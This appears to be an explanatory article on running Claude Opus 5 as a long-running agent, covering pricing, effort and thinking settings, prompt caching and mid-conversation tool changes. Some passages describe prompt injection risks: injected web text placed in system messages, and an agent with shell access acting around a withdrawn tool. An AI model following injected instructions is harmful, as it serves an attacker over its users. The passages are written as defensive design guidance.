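# Claude Opus 5 as a long-running agent, and the API and developer tools released with it

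## What Claude Opus 5 is and how a long-running agent works

Claude Opus 5 is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic released on 24 July 2026. Anthropic sells it mainly for agents that write software and do office work. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. A long-running agent works through many of these steps, for hours or longer, with little human input. Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5 after two months, so Opus 5's launch rankings apply only to July 2026.

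Developers use the model through an API, which lets their programs send it requests. They pay by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. Opus 5 costs $5 per million tokens (MTok) of input and $25 per MTok of output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Its context window, the most text it can take into account at once, is one million tokens, and a single reply can be up to 128,000 tokens long. The model accepts text and images and produces text.

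Claude Opus 5 went on sale the same day on Anthropic's API, Amazon's cloud, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, it is also the default model on the Max plan and the strongest model available on the Pro plan. A fast mode runs around 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, and a batch service runs jobs that can wait at half price.

### Its place among Anthropic's models

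Anthropic released new models almost monthly in the summer of 2026. All the models in the table have the same context window and output limit, so they differ in price and ability.

| Model | Released | Price per MTok, input / output | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | $5 / $25 | Previous Opus model |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | $10 / $50 | Most capable model on general sale |
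| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | $2 / $10 | Cheaper and faster |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | $5 / $25 | Between Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 in price |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | $4 / $20 | Successor to Opus 5 |

Claude Mythos 5 came out with Fable 5, but only for participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity work. After an interruption, Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July. When Opus 5 appeared, Sonnet 5's price was still introductory and was due to rise to $3 and $15 in September. Anthropic dropped the increase on 10 August (Anthropic, *Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026), so the price gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 stayed wider than buyers in July had reason to expect.

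Opus 5 and Fable 5 differ in data retention as well as price. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days but does not require this for general access to Opus 5. The difference matters to firms with confidential material.

### One run, step by step

To do something such as run a command or search the web, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that other software carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a contract in which the developer states which operations are available and what inputs they take, and the model chooses when to use them. The harness is the program around the model that sends it messages, runs its tool calls and determines when to stop. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contains a harness, and developers can build one into their own products.

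Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example, in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. With the parts of each request filled in, the run goes like this:

1. The harness sends the first request. It holds the system prompt (standing instructions for the whole session), the list of tools with a description of each, and the user's message.
2. The model thinks, then writes a tool call to run the project's tests. Thinking is reasoning that the model writes before or between its visible outputs, and Anthropic bills it as output. The reply carries a stop reason, a short code which here means that the model is waiting for a tool.
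3. The harness runs the tests, finds three failures and sends the output back. That completes the first turn.
4. In the second turn the model asks to read auth.ts and the file of tests, and the harness returns the contents of both.
5. In the third turn the model edits auth.ts and runs the tests again. All three pass.
6. In the fourth turn the model writes a plain report that the bug is fixed. The reply contains no tool call, so the harness ends the loop and hands the user the report, along with the token count and the cost.

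Opus 5 uses adaptive thinking, which means the model decides how much to think. Thinking is on by default, and developers can turn it off. The effort setting has five levels, from low to max, and controls how much the model thinks and does on a task.

The loop can also end early if a reply hits its length limit or a safety classifier blocks it. The classifier is a separate model that checks requests and outputs for dangerous content. A fallback runs the blocked request again on another model, and automatic fallback was one of two features that Anthropic released in beta with Opus 5. Developers turn on such unfinished features with a beta header, an extra line in the API request.

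The harness largely determines how much freedom the agent has. A developer can approve some tools in advance, forbid others, or require a person's approval each time. When the harness blocks a tool call, the model gets a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. By default, Anthropic's harness sets no limit on turns or spending. A cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped the agent in the example after it read the files and before it changed anything.

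### What builds up as a run gets longer

Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* explains that the API is stateless, so the developer's program always sends the full conversation history. Each new request repeats the system prompt, the tool list, the user's message, the model's earlier replies and every tool result so far. By the fourth turn of the bug fix, the model receives both files and two sets of test output again to write a one-line report.

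This repetition hardly matters over four turns, but it comes to dominate the bill over a long run. If the first request has s tokens and each turn adds k more, then N turns send Ns + kN(N − 1)/2 tokens of input, and the second term grows with the square of the number of turns. For example, if a run starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a turn, ten turns send 190,000 tokens, which cost $0.95 at Opus 5's input price. A hundred turns send 10.9 million tokens, which cost $54.50, or 57 times as much for ten times as many turns.

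The prompt cache removes most of this cost. It stores the processing of the unchanged beginning of a request, which makes repeating that part cheaper and faster. Anthropic's specification page for the model, *Claude Opus 5*, lists cache reads at $0.50 per MTok, a tenth of the normal rate. Writing to the cache costs $6.25 per MTok for a copy that lasts five minutes, or $10 for one that lasts an hour. If every turn of the hundred-turn run can read the previous request from the cache, the input costs about $6.65 instead of $54.50. But the saving depends on the beginning staying exactly the same. The tool list sits near the top of each request, so changing an agent's tools partway through a run used to be expensive. Anthropic's other beta feature allows such changes without losing the cache.

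The context window fills gradually, because nothing leaves it between turns, though one large file or a command with long output can add thousands of tokens. When the window is nearly full, Anthropic's harness compacts the conversation by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a project file that the harness sends with every request. An agent can also hand part of its task to a subagent, a separate model instance that starts with a fresh conversation and adds only its final answer to the main agent's history.

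A longer task also gives an agent more chances to fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and no mistake is ever repaired, a four-step task succeeds 96% of the time and a hundred-step task only 37%. This calculation underestimates success in one respect, because real agents do repair mistakes, as the second test run in the example allows, but it overestimates success by treating errors as independent. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentRewind* that an early error can spread through both the agent's context and the files and systems it has changed, and that later actions may not easily reverse it. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), plans also go stale on long tasks, and an agent may base a new plan on a faulty observation.

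A model's mistakes can also make it more likely to err again once they are in its history, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. The paper reviews annotated failures on three agent benchmarks by hand and judges that in roughly 20% of those on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text), the agent repeated earlier mistakes until the attempt failed. These figures are rough because, as the paper acknowledges, deciding which steps were correct is subjective on such tasks. The study also came out ten months before Opus 5.

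In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or message to steer an agent that reads it. An agent that reads for hours is more exposed than one that answers a single question, because it reads more outside text.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) attributes the difficulty of long tasks more to maintaining coherent progress over many linked actions than to any single action. Agents often lose track of what the task requires, what they have already done and what they have found out. The paper cites a finding by the evaluator METR that the length of task advanced agents can complete has doubled about every seven months, and lately about every four. It also cautions that the ability to complete longer tasks does not by itself make an agent reliable.

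### What Anthropic claimed for Opus 5

Anthropic makes five main claims for Opus 5. Together they bear on all of these problems, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. Opus 5 gives better results than Opus 4.8 at the same price. The price per token is indeed the same, but a model that uses more tokens costs more per task. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* recalls that Opus 4.7 ended up 30 to 40 percent dearer per task than Opus 4.6 at identical rates. The fair test is the total bill for finished work.
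2. It comes close to Fable 5 at half the price. Here too the cost per task decides. The early signs were good: The Decoder added that the first independent benchmarks had Opus 5 costing less than Fable 5 and often doing better, and the developer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, noted on launch day that it led the ranking of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.
3. It is much better at checking its own work and keeps going until it succeeds. Anthropic supported this partly with anecdotes, such as an engineer's session in which the model had no live market data to check its code against and built its own test program. A proper test compares what an agent reports with the state of the work it leaves behind.
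4. It needs less supervision. In the launch post this claim comes mostly from customers. One wrote that the model's judgment "lets us trust it with less oversight", and another that it asked for help only with judgment calls. Neither gave a count of how often a person had to step in, or should have.
5. It takes fewer reckless actions. Anthropic called Opus 5 its safest model yet at avoiding actions with side effects that are hard to reverse. The evidence was its own testing before release, mostly in an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and records from real deployments would be a harder test.

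Anthropic calls Opus 5 a "step change" in the release notes and on the specification page, though not in the launch post. The specification page says the largest gains are in deep reasoning, in agentic and long tasks, and in how well the model uses extra computation. The comparison is only with Opus 4.8 and the Opus tier. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* promised only a "modest but tangible improvement", so the change of wording is probably significant.

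Anthropic also said where Opus 5 was not ahead. Its *System Card* (2026), the report on abilities, safety tests and risks published with the model, rates Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5. In the launch post, Anthropic ranked Mythos 5 higher in biology research and offensive cybersecurity. Opus 5 found software vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos 5 but was far behind at turning them into working attacks, and Anthropic had deliberately not trained it on cyber tasks. In biology, the company still saw "important limitations on long-running, autonomous research tasks". This is a notable reservation about a model sold for long runs, though it concerns laboratory science, not software.

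### What came after

Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says it matches Fable 5.1, the September update of Fable 5, on most work, and that it is much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions and more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection. It costs $4 per MTok of input and $20 per MTok of output. Long runs save more than those prices suggest, because cache reads fell from $0.50 to $0.20 per MTok and cache writes from $6.25 to $5, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). The input of the hundred-turn run above now costs about $3.20, less than half of what it costs on Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* estimates that typical workloads cost 40% less, partly because the model also uses fewer tokens per task. Sonnet 5.5 came out on 28 September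 and Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, on 7 October, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

Opus 5 is still on sale at its original price. Its specification page, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, now lists it as a legacy model that Anthropic will not retire before 24 July 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a legacy model as one that gets no further updates and may later be given a withdrawal date, with at least 60 days' notice to customers who use it. Amazon Bedrock and Google's version of the service set their own retirement dates, so a team running an agent on either has to check there.

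## Effort levels and thinking: controlling how much work the model does

The effort setting is a developer's main control over how long an Opus 5 run takes and what it costs. The default is high, the middle of the five levels. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, the model still thinks about hard enough problems, but less than it would at a higher level.

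### What effort changes

Effort affects thinking most directly. The table shows how each level affects thinking, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, and the typical uses Anthropic gives for that level across its models.

| Level | Thinking | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| low | Minimal, and none on simple tasks | Simple tasks that need speed and low cost, such as a subagent's |
| medium | Moderate, sometimes none on simple queries | Agent tasks that balance speed, cost and quality |
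| high (default) | Almost always, and deep on complex tasks | Complex reasoning, difficult coding, agent tasks |
| xhigh | Always, with extended exploration | Agent and coding runs of over 30 minutes that use millions of tokens |
| max | Always, with no limit on depth | The deepest reasoning, whatever it costs |

Effort also changes how the model uses tools and explains its work. At lower levels it tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one call and start work without explaining its plan. At higher levels it may make more calls, explain its plan first and summarise its changes in detail. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that effort governs how many files the model reads, how much it checks, and how far it goes before consulting the user. In the bug fix described earlier, a low-effort agent might stop as soon as the three tests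 pass, while a high-effort agent might also look for the same bug elsewhere in the code.

According to the same guide, the model at low effort tends to ask the user for missing context instead of using tokens to find it. This saves money when someone is available to answer, but it is a drawback in an unattended run, where nobody may answer for hours.

Lowering effort makes Opus 5 think less but does not reliably shorten its visible answers, according to Anthropic's advice for the model. Anthropic's general description of the setting differs, saying that effort affects all output, including the text of the reply. Opus 5 also writes longer answers and files than Opus 4.8 by default. A team that lowers effort to get shorter reports may therefore get reports of the same length with less thought behind them. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* recommends asking for brevity in the system prompt,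 with a reminder near the end if the prompt is long, and adding a separate instruction about the length of any documents the model writes.

### Choosing a level

For Opus 5, Anthropic advises developers to start at high effort and to use low and medium "liberally" where their own tests show that quality doesn't drop. It recommends xhigh for demanding coding and agent work, and max when a task justifies unlimited token use. For Opus 4.8, it advised starting coding agents at xhigh and going lower only after measuring the effect. A team that keeps xhigh when moving from Opus 4.8 may be paying for thinking it doesn't need.

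The level names are also a poor guide when a team changes models, because Anthropic changed the token allocation behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. It tells developers to test every level again on their own tasks. A lower setting may be enough for code review. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 remains accurate at finding bugs at lower effort, and suggests a fast pass when a change comes in and a more thorough pass later.

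The case for max is weaker. Anthropic's migration guide warns of diminishing returns and of overthinking on simpler tasks. Benchmark scores mostly rise with effort, but CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, found that more effort did not always help.

Higher effort also needs a higher max_tokens, the setting that limits the combined length of the model's thinking and answer in one reply. At xhigh and max, Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 tokens, half of what the model can produce in one reply, to leave room for thinking and acting across tool calls and subagents. If the limit is too low, the reply breaks off, and its stop reason shows that it ran out of tokens. The developer can raise the limit if the task needed the reasoning, or lower the effort if the model was overthinking.

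With max_tokens set to 64,000, a reply can cost up to $1.60 at Opus 5's output price. The limit applies to each request separately, so it does not cap the cost of a run. A hundred such requests could cost up to $160 in output alone.

### Thinking by default

Opus 5 uses adaptive thinking when a request has no thinking field, whereas Opus 4.8 thinks only if the request turns thinking on. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, notes that Opus 5 is the first Opus model with this default, which Sonnet 5 introduced. Anthropic lists the new default as one of two breaking changes, which can stop existing code from working.

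The amount of thinking varies by request. The model may answer a simple factual question immediately but reason at length about a difficult bug. It can also think between tool calls, which older models needed special configuration to do. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives the example of a user who asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. The model thinks, calls a calculator and gets $7,500. It thinks again, queries a database for the average and gets $5,200. After thinking a third time, it answers that the revenue is 44% above average. Without thinking between calls, it would reason only once, before the first call. In a long run, thinking between calls gives the model a chance to notice that a result does not fit its plan.

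At any effort level, the model can skip thinking on a request that only processes a tool result. *Adaptive thinking*, Amazon's guide for customers who use the model through AWS, says that Claude always thinks at high effort, but Anthropic says "almost always". Code should therefore handle replies that contain no thinking.

#### What thinking costs

Thinking counts as output, so the cost of a request can rise sharply even though the price per token stays the same. A 2,000-token answer costs $0.05 on Opus 5. If the model first writes 6,000 tokens of thinking, the total output of 8,000 tokens costs $0.20. With an old max_tokens setting of 4,000, the same reply would break off partway through the thinking, and the developer would pay $0.10 and get no answer.

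Opus 5 keeps the thinking from earlier turns in the conversation, and Anthropic bills it again as input each time the harness sends it back. The 6,000 tokens in the example cost $0.15 to generate. If the agent runs for another 99 turns and reads them from the prompt cache each time, the reads add about $0.30. Developers can have the API clear old thinking from the conversation, which also frees space in the context window.

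Developers pay for this thinking, and the usage data in each response give the number of thinking tokens. In one of Anthropic's examples, they make up 312 of 348 output tokens. By default, Opus 5 returns each thinking block with its text left empty. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a display setting returns a summary written by a different model, and that no setting returns the raw reasoning. The charge is the same with or without the summary. Opus 5 may also refuse a request to write out its reasoning in the answer. Anyone investigating why an agent took a particular action therefore has a summary of its reasoning at best.

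#### Code that expects text first

Thinking also changes the layout of a reply. The API returns a list of content blocks, each labelled with a type such as text, thinking or tool use. When a model answers without thinking or calling a tool, the first block is the answer, so many programs read it with `content[0].text` (the text of the first block). On Opus 5 the first block is often a thinking block, which has no text field, so these programs fail. A program that displays the reply as it arrives has the same problem if it treats the first block as text. The fix is to select blocks by type rather than position.

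Testing can miss this fault. Because the model decides when to think, an easy test question may get a reply with no thinking block, especially at low or medium effort, and the old code will work. The code then breaks when a real user asks a harder question and the reply includes a thinking block.

### Turning thinking off

Developers can restore the old behaviour by setting thinking to disabled, but only at high effort or below. The API rejects a request that combines disabled thinking with xhigh or max effort, returning a 400 error. Opus 4.8 accepts the combination, so this is the other breaking change. Developers can fix the error by allowing thinking or lowering the effort to high.

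Anthropic notes that the API checks every request independently. An agent could start at high effort with thinking disabled, work for hours, and then fail when the harness raises the effort to xhigh for a difficult step. Still, an explicit error is easier to trace than a higher bill caused by old requests that now include thinking.

Switching thinking off has side effects even where the API allows it. The more serious one for agents is that Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call into its visible answer as ordinary text. The reply looks complete, but it contains no structured tool call, so the harness runs nothing. A harness that treats a reply without a tool call as the end of the job, as in the bug-fix example, would stop with the work unfinished. If the conversation continues, the stray text stays in the history and affects later turns. Anthropic says this happens most often in tool-heavy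 work such as search, but gives no rate.

The model can also leak internal XML tags, the markers that separate its reasoning from its answer, into the text users see. Telling it not to think makes this more likely. For products that must run without thinking, Anthropic supplies a short system prompt instruction. The instruction lets the model write a sentence before a tool call, tells it to say so when no tool fits the request, and forbids internal tags in general terms, which works better than naming the thinking tags specifically.

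Anthropic recommends lowering the effort rather than turning thinking off. It says that for most tasks, thinking at low effort gives better results than no thinking, at a similar cost. It publishes no figures for this comparison, but a team can easily test this on its own tasks. Opus 5.5 also removes the option of turning thinking off, rejecting requests that disable it at any effort level. Its default effort is medium, so requests that don't specify effort drop one level when a team moves from Opus 5.

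### Why an agent must return thinking blocks unchanged

The harness resends the history with every request, and that history has to include the model's thinking. Each thinking block carries a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the harness returns the block, the API decrypts the signature and restores the reasoning for the model, even if the block looks empty to the developer.

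Anthropic's tool-use example shows the exchange. A user asks about the weather in Paris, and the developer has supplied a weather tool.

1. The model replies with a thinking block and a tool call for Paris.
2. The harness saves the whole reply, runs the tool and gets a temperature of 88°F.
3. The harness sends a second request, containing the user's question, the model's reply exactly as it arrived, and the tool result.
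4. The model picks up its earlier reasoning and answers with the temperature.

For the model, the tool call is a pause within a single response. If the thinking were missing, the model's context would include the request for the weather but not the reasoning behind it. That would matter little here, but in a long debugging job, the missing thinking could be the explanation for a whole series of edits.

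The API enforces the rule by returning a 400 error if a harness edits or reorders thinking blocks, or drops some of them, during a tool-use loop. A program can cause this accidentally by deleting blocks that look empty or rebuilding the message from its text and tool calls. Anthropic also warns about redacted thinking, a separate block type for reasoning that the API has encrypted for safety reasons. A filter that keeps only blocks labelled "thinking" will lose these. The simplest safe design is to store each reply and return it unchanged.

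If the harness switches thinking on or off between a tool call and its result, the API runs that request without thinking and returns no error. The developer can detect this only by checking whether the reply contains thinking blocks.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on Opus 5.5 and several other recent models, the API also checks whether the system prompt, the tool list or any message before a thinking block has changed, and can reject the request if so. The API doesn't check this on Opus 5, so a harness that edits old messages may run without errors there and fail after an upgrade to one of these models.

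### Changing effort during a run

Long runs mix hard steps with routine ones, so a single effort level is often wasteful. Until September, though, changing the level partway through could make the prompt cache useless, because the API writes the effort level into the prompt and a new level changes the beginning of the request.

Anthropic demonstrates this with three requests to Opus 4.8 about the same passage of a novel. The second request read 3,546 tokens from the cache. For the third, the developer lowered the effort from high to medium, and the API read nothing from the cache and stored all 3,546 tokens again. The loss is trivial at that size, but for an Opus 5 agent with 200,000 tokens of history, the same change would cost $1.25 to rewrite the cache instead of $0.10 to read it.

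Per-message effort removes the penalty. The developer adds a system message that sets a new level for later turns, and everything before it stays the same, so the cache still works. Anthropic released the beta on 1 September 2026 on its own API and on 3 September on Google Cloud, according to its release notes, and its launch post for Opus 5 lists only the tool-change and fallback betas. Some launch-day reviews described per-message effort as already part of Opus 5, which may be partly because the name of the beta header includes the date 1 July.

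Where per-message effort is not available, a harness can add "Please think hard before responding" to the newest message before a planning step, and ask for a direct answer before a routine confirmation. This leaves the cache intact, but Anthropic warns that the results can depend on the exact wording. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* also suggests changing the effort level when something else, such as compaction, is about to break the cache anyway.

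### Fast mode

Fast mode shortens the wait without changing how much work the model does. It runs the same model on a faster configuration, and Anthropic reports no difference in ability. Fast mode for Opus 5 costs $10 per MTok of input and $50 per MTok of output, so the $0.20 reply in the earlier example would cost $0.40.

According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the speed-up is at most 2.5 times, and it mainly affects how quickly the model writes. Fast mode does little to shorten the delay before the first word and doesn't change how long tools take to run. If an agent works for ten hours, with the model writing for six and tools running for four, fast mode would cut the run to about 6.4 hours at best, while doubling the price of every token.

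Fast mode therefore suits work in which a person is waiting. Anthropic recommends it in Claude Code for rapid iteration and live debugging, and advises turning it off when cost matters more than speed. Fast mode has its own rate limit, and a program that exceeds it must wait or resend the request at standard speed. Fast mode does not work with the half-price batch service.

Fast mode on Opus 5 is still a research preview, and developers have to join a waitlist or ask their account manager for access. On Opus 5.5, it left preview on 15 October 2026 and costs $8 and $40 per MTok, so a team that needs the speed now has little reason to seek it on Opus 5.

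## Changing tools during a conversation without losing the prompt cache

Until July 2026, a harness that changed an agent's tools mid-run lost its entire prompt cache. Anthropic's tool-change beta lets developers add and remove tools while keeping the cache, by putting the change at the end of the request instead of the beginning. Switching to fast mode partway through a run still loses most of the cache.

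### How the API matches a request to the cache

Before the model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt into an internal working state. Anthropic calls this step prefill and describes it as the part of handling input that takes the most computation. The prompt cache saves this state for reuse, which doesn't change the model's answer.

Caching is optional. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that a developer turns it on by marking a point in the request, called a breakpoint, or by setting one field that moves the breakpoint forward as the conversation grows. The API computes a hash, a short code derived from everything up to the breakpoint, and stores the working state under it. On the next request, the API computes the hash again and looks for a match. If it finds none, it steps back one content block at a time, checking up to 20 positions. Any difference in the text changes every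 hash after it, so the API can reuse only what comes before the first difference.

The match has to be exact to the byte, so it's easy to lose the cache by accident. A timestamp in the system prompt is enough to break the match, and so is a programming language that shuffles the order of fields when it writes a request, as Go and Swift can. An agent can also miss the cache by adding too many blocks at once. In one of Anthropic's examples, the API stored an entry at block 15 and the next request ended at block 35. The search covered blocks 35 to 16 and missed the entry by one block. A second breakpoint at block 15 would have found it, and the API allows four per request.

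A cache miss makes a request slower and more expensive without producing an error. Developers can detect one from the token counts in each response. They can also ask the API to report where two requests diverged, an option that left beta on 23 September 2026.

The default cached copy lasts five minutes, and each use renews it at no extra charge. The five minutes start when the request does, so a reply that takes four minutes to write leaves about one minute for the tool to run. If an agent with 200,000 tokens of history waits eight minutes for a test suite, the cache expires and storing the history again costs $1.25. A one-hour copy costs $2.00 to write, and the extra $0.75 pays for itself the first time a tool takes longer than five minutes.

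### Why changing tools used to be expensive

The API assembles every request in the same order: tool definitions, then the system prompt, then the messages. A tool definition contains the tool's name, its description and the inputs it takes. Tool definitions rarely change in a simple application, so it makes sense to put them first. But a change to any part of the request invalidates the cache for that part and everything after it.

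| Change during a run | Parts of the cache lost |
|---|---|
| Adding, removing or editing a tool definition | Tools, system prompt and messages |
| Turning web search or citations on or off | System prompt and messages |
| Switching between fast and standard speed | System prompt and messages |
| Changing the setting that forces or forbids tool use | Messages |
| Adding images where there were none, or removing them all | Messages |

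In a long agent run, messages make up nearly all of the request, so each change listed in the table means processing nearly all of it again. Adding a tool with a 200-token definition to a 200,000-token conversation meant reprocessing all 200,000 tokens.

Developers had several ways to avoid this. The simplest was to declare every tool at the start and never change the list, but tool definitions can be long. Anthropic's engineering blog gives an example of more than 50 tools whose definitions take up about 72,000 tokens. The tools came from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. Anthropic has seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own work. On Opus 5, carrying 72,000 tokens of definitions through a hundred turns costs about $4 even with perfect caching, more than half the $6.65 total input cost of the hundred-turn run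 described earlier. According to the post, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong inputs, especially when tools have similar names. A fixed list also leaves risky tools available for the whole run.

Deferred loading saves most of the tokens that loading every tool definition up front would use. As Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* describes it, the developer declares all the tools but marks the less common ones with `defer_loading`, which keeps their definitions out of the beginning of the prompt. When the model needs one of these tools, it uses a search tool to find it, and the API adds the definition at that point in the conversation, which preserves the cache. However, the model decides when to search, so the developer has little control over which tools are available when, and searching can only add tools, not remove them.

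A harness could also hand the work to a subagent with a different tool list, which leaves the main conversation unchanged. However, the subagent can use the main conversation's cache only if both requests begin identically and use the same model and effort level. Different tools make the requests begin differently, so the subagent has to build its own cache. The main agent's cache lasts five minutes by default, so it expires if the main agent waits longer than that for the subagent.

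### How a tool change works

The beta combines a fixed tool list with short notices about which tools are available. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* gives the format, which works like this with the original July version:

1. The harness includes the beta header `mid-conversation-tool-changes-2026-07-01` in its requests.
2. It declares every tool the agent might need in the `tools` list. The model can use each one from the start unless its entry contains `"defer_loading": true`. At least one tool must be available from the start, or the API returns a 400 error.
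3. When the available tools should change, the harness adds a message with the role "system" to the end of the conversation. The message contains a `tool_addition` or `tool_removal` block for each change.
4. The harness keeps that message in the history and sends it again with every later request. To reverse a change, it adds another message.

Suppose a coding agent has finished its edits and a person has approved the release. The harness could withdraw the editing tool and offer a deployment tool with this message:

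```json
{
  "role": "system",
  "content": [
    {"type": "tool_removal",
     "tool": {"type": "tool_reference", "name": "edit_file"}},
    {"type": "tool_addition",
     "tool": {"type": "tool_reference", "name": "deploy_build"}}
  ]
}
```

The `tools` list still contains both tools, with `deploy_build` marked as deferred, so the beginning of the request matches the cache. From this message onward, the API offers the model `deploy_build` and no longer offers `edit_file`. The earlier edits and their results stay in the history, so the model still has a record of what it changed. The definition of `edit_file` also stays at the top of the prompt, so removing a tool saves no tokens, while deferring a tool saves tokens until the harness adds it.

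#### Where the message can go

A tool change has to come directly after a user message and before the model's next reply. Tool results count as a user message, so in a normal agent loop the harness returns the results and then adds the change. The API rejects a change placed between a tool call and its result, or at the start of the conversation. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and a reply can pause partway through using them. In that case the harness has to let the model finish the reply before changing any tools. The API also returns an error if the change names a tool that is missing from the `tools` list.

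#### Supported models and later additions

At launch, the beta covered Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Customers who use Opus 5 through Amazon Bedrock also need to turn on the beta there, according to AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*. OpenRouter supports tool changes only through its version of Anthropic's Messages API, so programs that use its other interfaces have to keep a fixed list of tools.

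The July version requires the developer to know every tool in advance, which is a serious limitation for long runs. If a user connects a calendar three hours into a job, the harness cannot offer it without editing the `tools` list and losing the cache. Anthropic fixed this on 22 September with a new header, `inline-tools-2026-09-15`, which lets a `tool_addition` block contain a full tool definition. The harness can also replace a tool's definition by sending a new one under the same name. With another header, it can add all the tools from an MCP server at once, while keeping the server's address and access token outside the conversation.

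The newer header also covers everything the July one does, so new code needs only the newer one. Even with the newer header, the harness still has to declare Anthropic's computer-use and browser tools at the start, and no more than 10,000 tools added during the conversation can be available at once.

### What it saves

The longer the history when the tools change, the more the beta saves. At Anthropic's prices for Opus 5, a 200,000-token history costs $0.10 to read from the cache and $1.25 to write to it again. Ten tool changes at about that length cost about $1.00 with the beta and $12.50 without it.

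This example leaves out the few tokens in each new message and assumes a constant history length. It also assumes ten changes late in a run, which is a lot. The hundred-turn run from earlier, which starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a turn, is more typical. If the harness edits the tool list at turns 25, 50 and 75, it has to rewrite 318,000 tokens that it could have read from the cache. That adds $1.83 to the $6.65 input cost, or just over a quarter. Changing the tools once, near the start, would add very little.

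Changing tools costs less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, whether the cache is read or rewritten, but the ratio between the two costs is higher. Reading 200,000 tokens costs $0.04 and rewriting them costs $1.00, which is 25 times as much, compared with 12.5 times on Opus 5. A stronger reason to use the new method on Opus 5.5 is that an edited tool list can fail the model's check on the text before earlier thinking blocks. For models with this check, Anthropic advises only ever adding to a conversation.

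### Revealing and withdrawing tools during a run

Anthropic's migration guide recommends tool changes for agents that reveal or retire tools as a task advances. For example, an agent that moves a company's records to a new database could begin with tools that only read the old one. Once a person has approved the agent's plan, the harness adds a tool for writing to the new database. After the copy is complete, the harness replaces that tool with one that compares the two sets of records. Having fewer tools to choose from at each stage should reduce the selection errors that Anthropic describes, although Anthropic has published no measurements of this for the beta.

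Removing tools can also limit the damage from a mistake or a prompt injection. If an agent has sent all the emails its task requires and now only needs to read web pages, removing the email tool leaves one fewer tool for a malicious page to exploit.

This protection is only partial, because a `tool_removal` block changes what the API offers the model but doesn't cancel a password or close an account. An agent with access to a command line may still be able to send an email or deploy software without the dedicated tool. For tools that run on the developer's side, the harness should also refuse calls to a withdrawn tool, and the developer should revoke the underlying permission where possible. Removing the tool is still useful alongside a harness block because it keeps the agent from planning to use a tool it can't call.

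### Changing instructions during a run

Tool changes build on an earlier feature, mid-conversation system messages, which let a developer add an instruction without editing the system prompt. Anthropic introduced these messages with Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. They need no beta header when they contain only text. At first they worked only on that model, and Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* did not allow two in a row. In July Anthropic listed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as supporting them, and Opus 5 also accepts them. AWS lists Sonnet 5 as supported but Anthropic's current list does not include it, so a team using Sonnet 5 for part of a job should first test whether it accepts them.

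A developer might use a mid-conversation system message to require a safer form of database query after dozens of turns, or to tell the agent that its remaining token budget has fallen. It can also carry a new effort level. The developer could put the instruction in a user message instead, but the model gives system messages priority when the two conflict. A later system message also overrides an earlier one.

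The harness can use the feature to pass on something the user typed while the agent was working. In Anthropic's example, the agent has just run a test suite when the user asks it to update the changelog. The harness adds the request after the test results, and the model works it into the current job. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, so it advises developers to state what has changed instead of telling the model to ignore the user. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may treat a system message that follows a tool result as untrusted text, so for those models the user's words should go in the user message with the results.

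The higher priority creates a security risk. If a harness copies text from a web page or document into a system message, the model treats that text as the developer's instructions, and an attacker who controls the page would have more influence than the user, so outside text should stay in tool results.

#### Reminders that last one turn

Some harnesses repeat a short reminder after every set of tool results, such as one telling the model to request several files at once. If the reminders are ordinary system messages, every copy stays in the history, so a 50-token reminder adds 5,000 tokens over a hundred turns. Deleting the old copies would break the cache.

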